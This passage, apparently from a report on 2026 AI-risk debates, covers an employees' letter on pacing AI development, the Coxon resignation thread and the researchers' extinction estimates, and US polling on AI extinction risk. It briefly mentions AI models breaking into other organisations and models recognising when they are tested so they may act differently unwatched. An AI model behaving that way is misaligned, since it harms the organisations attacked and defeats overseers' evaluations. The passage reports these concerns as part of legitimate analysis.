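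This format let signatories state their individual views, which were hard to see in the earlier statements. The public learned that Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter only because two students wrote to him. Sawyer could publish his doubts on the same page as his signature, and Leo Gao of OpenAI could post his warning about a runaway chain reaction without implying that Sawyer agreed. The format also gave reporters quotations, and Axios used Gao's while CNN used Schulman's.

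Schulman wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies could all see that the others wanted to slow down. Comments build common knowledge better than bare signatures because they show what each person has in mind. But only about 6% of the signatories wrote one, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so. The comments don't show whether the other signatories' views are closer to Sawyer's or to Edwards-Appell's.

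The organisers also decide which comments readers see first. When the letter had 1,171 signatures, the five comments directly under the request were all measured in tone and came from Schulman, Zhao, Song, Chan and Laura Weidinger of Google. Gao's comment about a chain reaction was further down the page, below the first signatories.

### From a request for tools to a call for a slowdown

CNN syndicated its story, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). CNN reported in the first sentence that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development", but the signatories had not done so. NBC News told its readers that nobody was asking for a pause or slowdown now, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

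Some headlines dropped more of the letter's qualifications than others. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected several. NBC's headline, in which scientists "ask U.S. for tools to pace AI development", was accurate but left out the international effort. Bloomberg's omitted the tools and described workers calling on the government to pace growth. CNN's replaced "pace" with "slowdown". The AI Daily Brief's own title went further by attributing the request to the whole industry, when only a few per cent of the companies' employees had signed the letter.

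CNN's wording also spread to MediaPost, whose summary of *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026), published the same day, matches CNN's opening sentence almost word for word. An advertising executive who read only that page would have thought that AI developers wanted to slow down immediately. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) was accurate in the same space because its headline mentioned the tools.

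CNN's headline was partly defensible. "Slowdown" is a plainer word than "pace", and few people would click on a story about preparing for a possible slowdown later. CNN quoted the letter's actual request in its second paragraph. It also quoted Anthropic's statement, which mentioned "the ability to slow it", and Altman, who had suggested that same Tuesday that OpenAI and its rivals might have to pace development. Some signatories did want what CNN reported. One of OpenAI's best-known employees, who signed under the pseudonym Roon, would have pressed a magic button for a global slowdown that day. The headline fairly described the views of Roon and Gao, but not those of Sawyer or Hadfield, who also signed.

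In 2023, CAIS helped reporters exaggerate by writing a headline that was stronger than its statement. In 2026, the drafters chose a mild verb and asked only for preparation, but some news outlets still reported a stronger request. The cautious wording helped recruit signatories, who read the text before signing, but it was much less useful for telling the public what the signatories had agreed to.

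### Too weak, or too convenient

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the statement clause by clause and found it decent "by the standards of 2024". He liked the sentence on losing control. He objected most to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because he thinks AI also has the potential to kill everyone and that this potential is easier to realise. He said that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not open a joint statement by promising better commutes.

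Soares also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-in, while many signatories meant machines that escape control and replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Zvi agreed that this was better but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, but he called this one "masterfully worded" and believed nobody could have made it stronger without losing important names. That is plausible, since many commenters were doubtful even about "pace". But nobody tested a stronger version, so Zvi can't know how many names it would have lost.

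The most common complaint was that the signatories could just stop the work themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for asking the government to halt what they were doing. His objection is partly to CNN's version of the statement, since the statement itself doesn't ask anyone to halt. It still has some force, because OpenAI had paused its training after the break-in without waiting for the government. A company can evidently slow down alone for a while, but the signatories claim that it can't keep that up for long, and a short pause doesn't refute that.

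The AI Daily Brief expected the public to react badly to the argument. People inside the industry understand "competitive pressure" as a prisoner's dilemma, but outsiders may take it to mean that the companies don't want to stop making money while their rivals still are. It also complained that chief scientists and a chief executive could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria for slowing down. Leaving those out kept the coalition together, but it also meant the most powerful signatories committed to very little.

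Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, thought it outrageous that the two leading companies wanted the government to push for worldwide limits on the whole sector. Others accused the companies of trying to stop competitors from following them, a charge similar to the claim that extinction warnings are marketing. It did not help that, days earlier, almost every large technology company except Anthropic had signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models.

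Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on details that the signatories did not specify. A limit on only the most advanced models would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while their competitors caught up. Expensive licences for the whole sector might instead hold back those competitors.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a signatory from Google, answered the critics. He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and he suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if there weren't any. His acquaintances are a small sample, and his guess about the critics' motives is no better supported than their guesses about his. The 267 anonymous signatures are stronger evidence against the accusation of virtue signalling, because people who sign anonymously don't get public credit for it. They are not evidence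 against financial motives, since an anonymous employee may own shares.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. But sincerity would not settle the matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which discusses a later essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether an industry in that position should regulate itself. The July request is less open to this objection because it was addressed to a government, though the companies' part in its wording is harder to defend.

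### Washington's answer

Nolan reports that over the previous two months the US administration had already restricted some advanced systems and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. The statement refers to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares thought this phrase was there to make the situation look under control. Zvi read it as a pitch to the White House that presented the request as a continuation of existing policy.

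It would extend that policy considerably, though. Controls on release affect what customers can buy, but if AI systems are improving their successors inside a company, the dangerous work could happen before there is anything to release.

Altman said the day after the launch that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Two of Zvi's readers disagreed about whether the signatures would help. One thought that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own management, and that the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though they had built them. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

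The debate soon moved from preparing for a slowdown to actually slowing down. In August, Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* described much discussion of when pacing would be prudent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Within a week, Amodei had published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which borrowed the letter's title but argued for actually slowing down. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

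Vice President JD Vance responded that the companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). China, whose cooperation any international effort would need, called the idea a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported. Trump objected to slowing down, which Amodei had by then proposed. That objection is a weaker reason to refuse the July request, since a government that wants to stay ahead of China could still build the tools and leave them unused.

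## The September 2026 resignation thread and the researchers who backed it

On the evening of 8 September 2026, six weeks after the employees' letter, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pretraining for three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Within two days his first post had over 150 million views, and several people still working at AI companies had publicly agreed with him, though he had no statement for them to sign.

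### What Coxon wrote

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced all seven posts. In the first, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and denied that this was a marketing stunt.

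Most of the thread is about why people at the AI companies carry on. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He did not think a private company should make that gamble. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

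His sentence about extinction is a claim about what other people believe, so colleagues could confirm that he had described their beliefs correctly without showing that the beliefs were true. He also gave no probability, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to a likely one.

Coxon also did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure on it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. Axios called him a whistleblower in the article's title, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), although he had no misconduct to report.

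The first post had 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios. Newton (2026) reported 159 million the next day in *The AI safety vibe shift*, and the blogger paddo (2026) reported 169 million on 13 September in *I Agree With Jacob*. By comparison, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

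Those totals are for the post about gambling with lives. The post about killing everyone had 24.1 million views on 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). More people may have seen that claim through a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His reply, with Coxon's post quoted beneath it, had 40.2 million views. A view is one display of a post on a screen, so these figures don't measure how many people saw the posts or were persuaded by them.

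### What the others committed themselves to

Hubinger replied within an hour and a half of Coxon's post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

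His colleague Samuel Marks was just as blunt but less specific. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. His wording covers existential risk as well as extinction. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

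Others were more careful about what they claimed to know. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, gave no probability but wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers and that nobody had a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction", but he thought AI could go badly in several ways and that, at the current "frankly terrifying" pace, humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers thought they were building something that could kill everyone, and said his job had been to think about how to stop that.

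Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to the accusation that the warnings were marketing. He wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

Two much better-known researchers made public statements on 9 September. Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and in a footnote estimated it at 4% over one year and 15% over three.

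Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented Hinton and Christiano as backing Coxon. That's fair to Hinton, but Christiano was explaining why he had joined a board, and he mentioned neither Coxon nor extinction. He wrote that if people lost control of superintelligence "then most people could die", which is a weaker claim than human extinction.

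| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Ten years |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 10% is "reasonable" | None reported |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | 4% | One year |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | 15% | Three years |
| Wolfe | Literal extinction | Doesn't know | None |

These numbers should not be averaged, and they don't show that Christiano is more worried than Hubinger, because loss of control need not end in extinction. Christiano's figures do show that he expects the danger to grow, because a steady 4% a year would add up to less than 12% over three years. He said he used them to communicate roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that they were not the output of a model. Hubinger's figure was also a personal estimate.

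### A warning that nobody drafted

In July, 1,134 people had signed the same 160-word statement. There was no agreed text in September, so each speaker decided what probability to give, if any, and what tone to take. Wolfe could back the general worry without putting a number on extinction. If he had been asked to sign a statement like Hubinger's, he would have had to either sign it or refuse.

This freedom meant that nobody kept a record of who declined. On X, an employee who disagreed with Coxon could scroll past. Zeteo featured nine people sounding the alarm, which helps show what alarmed people think but not how many there are. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, guessed that a substantial group at the leading companies shared Coxon's views, but was not sure it was a majority.

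Coxon had some help publicizing the thread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, according to paddo, and three accounts that post about AI policy had shared it within another 15 minutes. Lambert suspected that Coxon had told safety campaigners in advance and asked them to spread the word. Both paddo and Lambert considered this normal for someone who leaves a job with a message, and it resembles the embargo FLI tried to keep on its pause letter. None of this is evidence that anyone arranged the replies from Anthropic.

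Coxon also gave up potential Anthropic equity to speak. He told Axios that he left after four months, when employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". By other accounts he joined in July and stayed about two months, but either way he left with no Anthropic equity. He still has equity in OpenAI, but he was, if anything, harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, so it's difficult to see the thread as a way of making money from that equity.

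According to paddo, Zvi called what followed a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had been hiding once they see others do so. Silent researchers come forward this way in the threshold example, and it may describe some of the people who replied, but it doesn't describe Hubinger. Many of the speakers in September, unlike most of their audience, were not new to the subject. Newton noted that Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years, and quoted a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill us "just murders us". Seventy signatories had also commented publicly on the July letter, and some of them were as frightened as Coxon.

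### Why this one spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023 and concluded that Coxon's argument was not obviously new. His main explanation for the thread's reach is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and 77% of people in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. There was no such anger when Hinton left Google in 2023.

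Newton put more weight on the Hugging Face attack and on Anthropic's own models breaking into other organisations. According to paddo, the replies made the difference, because insiders had stayed silent after earlier resignations but this time agreed. Any of these explanations could be right. Everything happened at once, so we can't tell from the view counts which mattered most, though Hubinger's 40 million views suggest that the replies at least helped.

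Lichtenberg also raised the less flattering possibility of what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more or less credible than Sharma's, which about 1 million people might have seen.

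### Do senior people soften their wording?

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders are least able to check this part of his thread because he named nobody, and no one has compared a private remark with a public one by the same person.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Marks's observation about senior employees is consistent with it, though he was describing how worried they are, not how they talk to reporters. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Axios journalists had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". The July letter's shared wording was mild and the comments below it were much blunter, though anyone could read both.

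But senior people have discussed the subject openly. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. Coxon told Axios that serious leaders were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction, and Gizmodo reported that he acknowledged he wasn't revealing hidden beliefs. Gizmodo found the reaction to his "not-at-all breaking news" baffling. If he is right about softening, it is mostly in tone and emphasis.

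Two days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning about self-improving AI. He favoured binding rules that might slow every company down. Newton thought the essay covered the same themes as Coxon "in less lacerating terms". Perhaps Pachocki was being diplomatic. He may also have been less sure, as Wolfe was, in which case his measured wording was honest. Coxon's impression could also be skewed, since people are more likely to confide their fears to a colleague who seems to share them.

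### The sceptics

Lambert, an AI researcher who works outside the two companies, thought Coxon was sincere but wrong. He put the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", but considered attacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological weapons well worth debating.

His reasons are mainly about speed. Hubinger and Coxon expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves rapidly. Lambert expects "lossy" self-improvement, because models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming still lack human intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide what to build and who gets the computing power. Christiano, in his September statement, called the evidence very uncertain but thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome chip shortages and produce more algorithmic progress in six months than in nearly a decade before.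 This is probably their most important disagreement, because if Lambert is right, people would have much more time to notice and correct mistakes.

Lambert also thinks that people at the companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement, though he acknowledges that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did. Working among people who share a strong belief is a good reason to discount how confident someone sounds, but this applies less to Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier.

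In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to the story about Coxon rather than the estimate. He argued that Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he ever trained a language model. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, and it funds much work on AI risk. Some of his evidence is thin, and he himself called the exact size of one grant "online gossip". If his account is right, it counts against the popular version of the story, in which a programmer saw something terrible at work and fled. Axios had encouraged that version by counting Coxon among people who had seen AI's peak capabilities "up close", but the thread contains no such story. Even if Coxon was worried before he took the job, he could still have described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

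Even the journalists who took the warnings most seriously complained that there was little to examine. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and a reporter at Fortune (2026) thought the post left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

### Why don't they leave?

Zeteo's writers were willing to believe the people who replied, but asked why they were still in their jobs. They also asked whether producing the missing plan wasn't Hubinger's job, and whether Thomas would still burn his equity once Anthropic went public. Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and described Hubinger's reply as a threat in the title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

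The word "threat" is unfair to someone who is trying to prevent the outcome. But the underlying complaint is serious, because nobody outside the companies agreed to run a 10% risk of extinction.

Marks gave the usual answer, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This justifies staying only if a company's presence reduces the danger by more than its research adds to it. Nobody who replied tried to show that it does. Every company can also make the same argument about the others. Coxon thought that anyone relying on that argument would need "extraordinary confidence" that no better path existed.

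The answer is more convincing for Hubinger, whose job is to make models safer, than for pretraining researchers like Coxon, who make them more capable. Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee at almost the same time as Coxon left Anthropic. He held much the same view of the industry as Coxon, but believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it did what the situation required. He asked the public to judge companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and it is sensible to judge him that way too.

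### How the companies answered

Anthropic first responded by telling CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Both companies had paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, Nolan reported.

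Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then went much further than his company's statement. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and on 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In an essay published the day before, which Brittney Ball summarises in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), he still considered the 2023 pause letter premature, because studying the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thought the situation was different because AI was helping to build its successors, including at Anthropic, and because of the Hugging Face attack.

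Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about what to do; paddo described their agreement as "on the diagnosis only". Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies.

### From September to late November

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that week to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026).

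Lichtenberg considered this response faster and more bipartisan than any earlier one, but some of it was already under way. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also temporarily pause advanced AI development, before Coxon posted. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, opened on 10 September, was into the Hugging Face attack. Coxon gave these politicians a much larger audience, though it is harder to name a measure that exists because of him.

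More individual warnings followed. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Another OpenAI researcher, who had worked on AI for over fifteen years, published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* arguing that pacing would not be enough. The researcher's main reason for alarm was that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so future tests may reveal almost nothing about how they would behave unwatched. Coxon had made a similar observation to Axios but gave it less weight.

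In November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) ran under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which presented this comparison as an estimate. The headline also identified him by his board seat, although he had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

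Christiano had become more worried since September, partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month. But the increase may be smaller than a jump from 4% to 10%, because his old figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms (10 is two and a half times 4, and 4 is four times 1). He also said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised him as seeing a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate is for a different question, with no one-year limit.

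His demand had also become more specific. In September he had written of slowing development "as necessary". Now he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He admitted that few people shared his view about a pause.

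On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Mills described a fear of releasing particular models. An employee could have that fear because of hacking or biological weapons, without expecting people to lose control of AI, let alone go extinct.

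## What the public says when asked about extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

On 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after CAIS published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the American think tank Rethink Priorities asked US adults whether they agreed with it. It estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In later polls on AI and human survival, the share of Americans who expressed worry has ranged from 27% to 73%, and much of that variation comes from how pollsters asked the question.

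### The CAIS sentence, put to the public

Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and analysed the answers of the 2,407 who finished and passed two attention checks. The invitation did not mention AI, so it did not particularly attract people with strong views on it. Rethink Priorities then estimated how answers varied with age, education, party, state and several other characteristics, and used those estimates to predict the answers of the whole adult population. This method can correct for a sample with too many graduates, for example, but not for differences between people who join Prolific and otherwise similar people who don't.

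People answered similarly when asked whether they supported the statement instead of whether they agreed with it. Fifty-eight percent supported it and 22% opposed it, and slightly more people were neutral than on the agreement question. A majority of every age group was in favour, though people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to object.

Rethink Priorities also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, and about 13% of people would say zero. The median was 15%, somewhat above the 5–10% it cites for AI researchers, and the average was 26% because a minority gave very high figures. Someone who answered 1% could still agree with the CAIS statement, which gives no probability. So not all of the 59% who agreed thought extinction was likely, and most of them may not have.

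The form of the question mattered a great deal. In April, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options, and an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, on a percentage scale, half of adults put the chance at 15% or more. Unless opinion had shifted enormously in under two months, some people must call an outcome "not at all likely" and also give it a chance of 15% or more. The two questions may also have covered different periods. Either way, a percentage from someone who has never thought about the subject is a very rough guide to what they believe, and Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into the figures.

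### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample the same question and invited people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities sorted these people's comments by theme, and a comment could have several themes.

The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. Other themes were that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%), that it was not a threat yet (21.6%), that people would always control it (8.8%), that it had benefits (8.8%), and that it was incapable of doing harm (5%).

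Those are shares of the people who disagreed, so only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed because they rejected the idea of extinction. Some of the other 93% may also have rejected it, since Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed or were neutral, and few people list every reason they have.

Many of the objections were to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. These respondents thought the comparison set a high bar, whereas Bruce Schneier had signed the statement because he thought it set a low one. Rethink Priorities pointed out that the respondents might still have supported a statement that AI was dangerous and needed attention.

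AI compares especially poorly with nuclear war as a perceived extinction risk. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2025 poll of 1,128 adult citizens, 55% chose nuclear war when asked to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Climate change, which CAIS had left out of its statement, was chosen by 34%, and a pandemic by 26%. Climate change was also a common answer among the people who told Rethink Priorities that something else should come first. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that something else should come first (43.3% to 27.8%).

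The "not yet" comments are the most specific to 2023. One person said they had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and that it still hadn't happened 39 years later. Another said Siri couldn't reliably take down their text messages. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people thought the weakness of current AI was a sufficient reason not to worry now, without explaining why there would be time to act later. Nobody has asked them again since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but some would presumably answer differently now.

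### YouGov's trend and the gap between liberals and conservatives

In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% said they were very concerned and 25% said they were somewhat concerned.

Earlier that year, YouGov had tested whether its wording was frightening people. In its first poll, it asked about the pause letter and mentioned fears of "profound risks" before asking about the end of the human race. It then ran a second poll that left out this lead-in and did not assume that AI could end humanity. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 10% who thought it impossible. Evidently, not every small change to a questionnaire affects people's answers.

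According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Overall concern has therefore probably risen, but by much less than 19 points unless moderates moved as far as liberals.

YouGov had published this comparison by 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. The interviews may have taken place just before the September warnings or during the first few days of them, so they are weak evidence about the warnings' effect. Even interviews in August would have come after the Hugging Face attack and the July letter.

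The political gap seems to be recent. In a study of 16 worries about AI published in October 2025, Travis M. of the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. On 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions and samples differed, so the two results don't show exactly when the gap opened, but YouGov's own trend also suggests that it is recent.

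One possible reason is that liberals were more willing to believe the people giving the warnings on this subject. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Conservatives may also have followed President Trump, who played down the danger. Both explanations could hold even if liberals know no more about AI than conservatives do.

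### The polls of autumn 2026

The London firm Public First ran the first of the autumn polls for Politico. It surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's thread, and asked how much risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, a total of 63%.

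Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language story from the Russian state news agency, gives the remaining answers as 15% for a small risk and 7% for no risk. Sputnik is not a source to rely on alone, but its other figures match The Express Tribune's. If these two figures are also right, 78% of Americans saw at least some risk, and about 15% didn't know.

"Almost certain" is an ambiguous option on a question about the size of a risk. Some of the 17% who chose it may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others that there is almost certainly a risk that it will.

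Some headlines reported a judgement about risk as an emotion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) did so mildly, since many people who see a moderate risk of extinction presumably fear it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went much further. When YouGov did give adult citizens a list of feelings about AI, in *AI* (2026), only 23% chose "scared", while 54% chose "cautious". YouGov ran that poll in the spring, so people may have become more frightened since, but Politico's figures don't show it.

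*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The words "could" and "potentially" make it easy to be concerned. The question also did not specify that the AI would act on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% autonomous AI agents, so some of the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned probably had human attackers in mind.

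CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This wording specifies AI as the actor but includes harms much less severe than extinction. Someone who expects a rogue system to shut down a hospital but not to wipe out humanity could truthfully say they were worried.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC had the best sample. They interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random selection instead of letting people volunteer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports results on the speed of development and what the government should prioritise, but none on extinction. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important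 for the government to keep AI under human control.

People can want human control of AI without expecting to lose it, and they can think AI is moving too fast for many reasons. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the film *Terminator*. A poll that counted him as worried about AI would be accurate but would show little about how he ranked extinction against unemployment.

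### How the question changes the number

Two more polls used the word "likely". Android Central reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which only 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Early in 2026, YouGov asked more broadly how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) gives the sample and dates.

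| Poll | Who answered | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% agreed |
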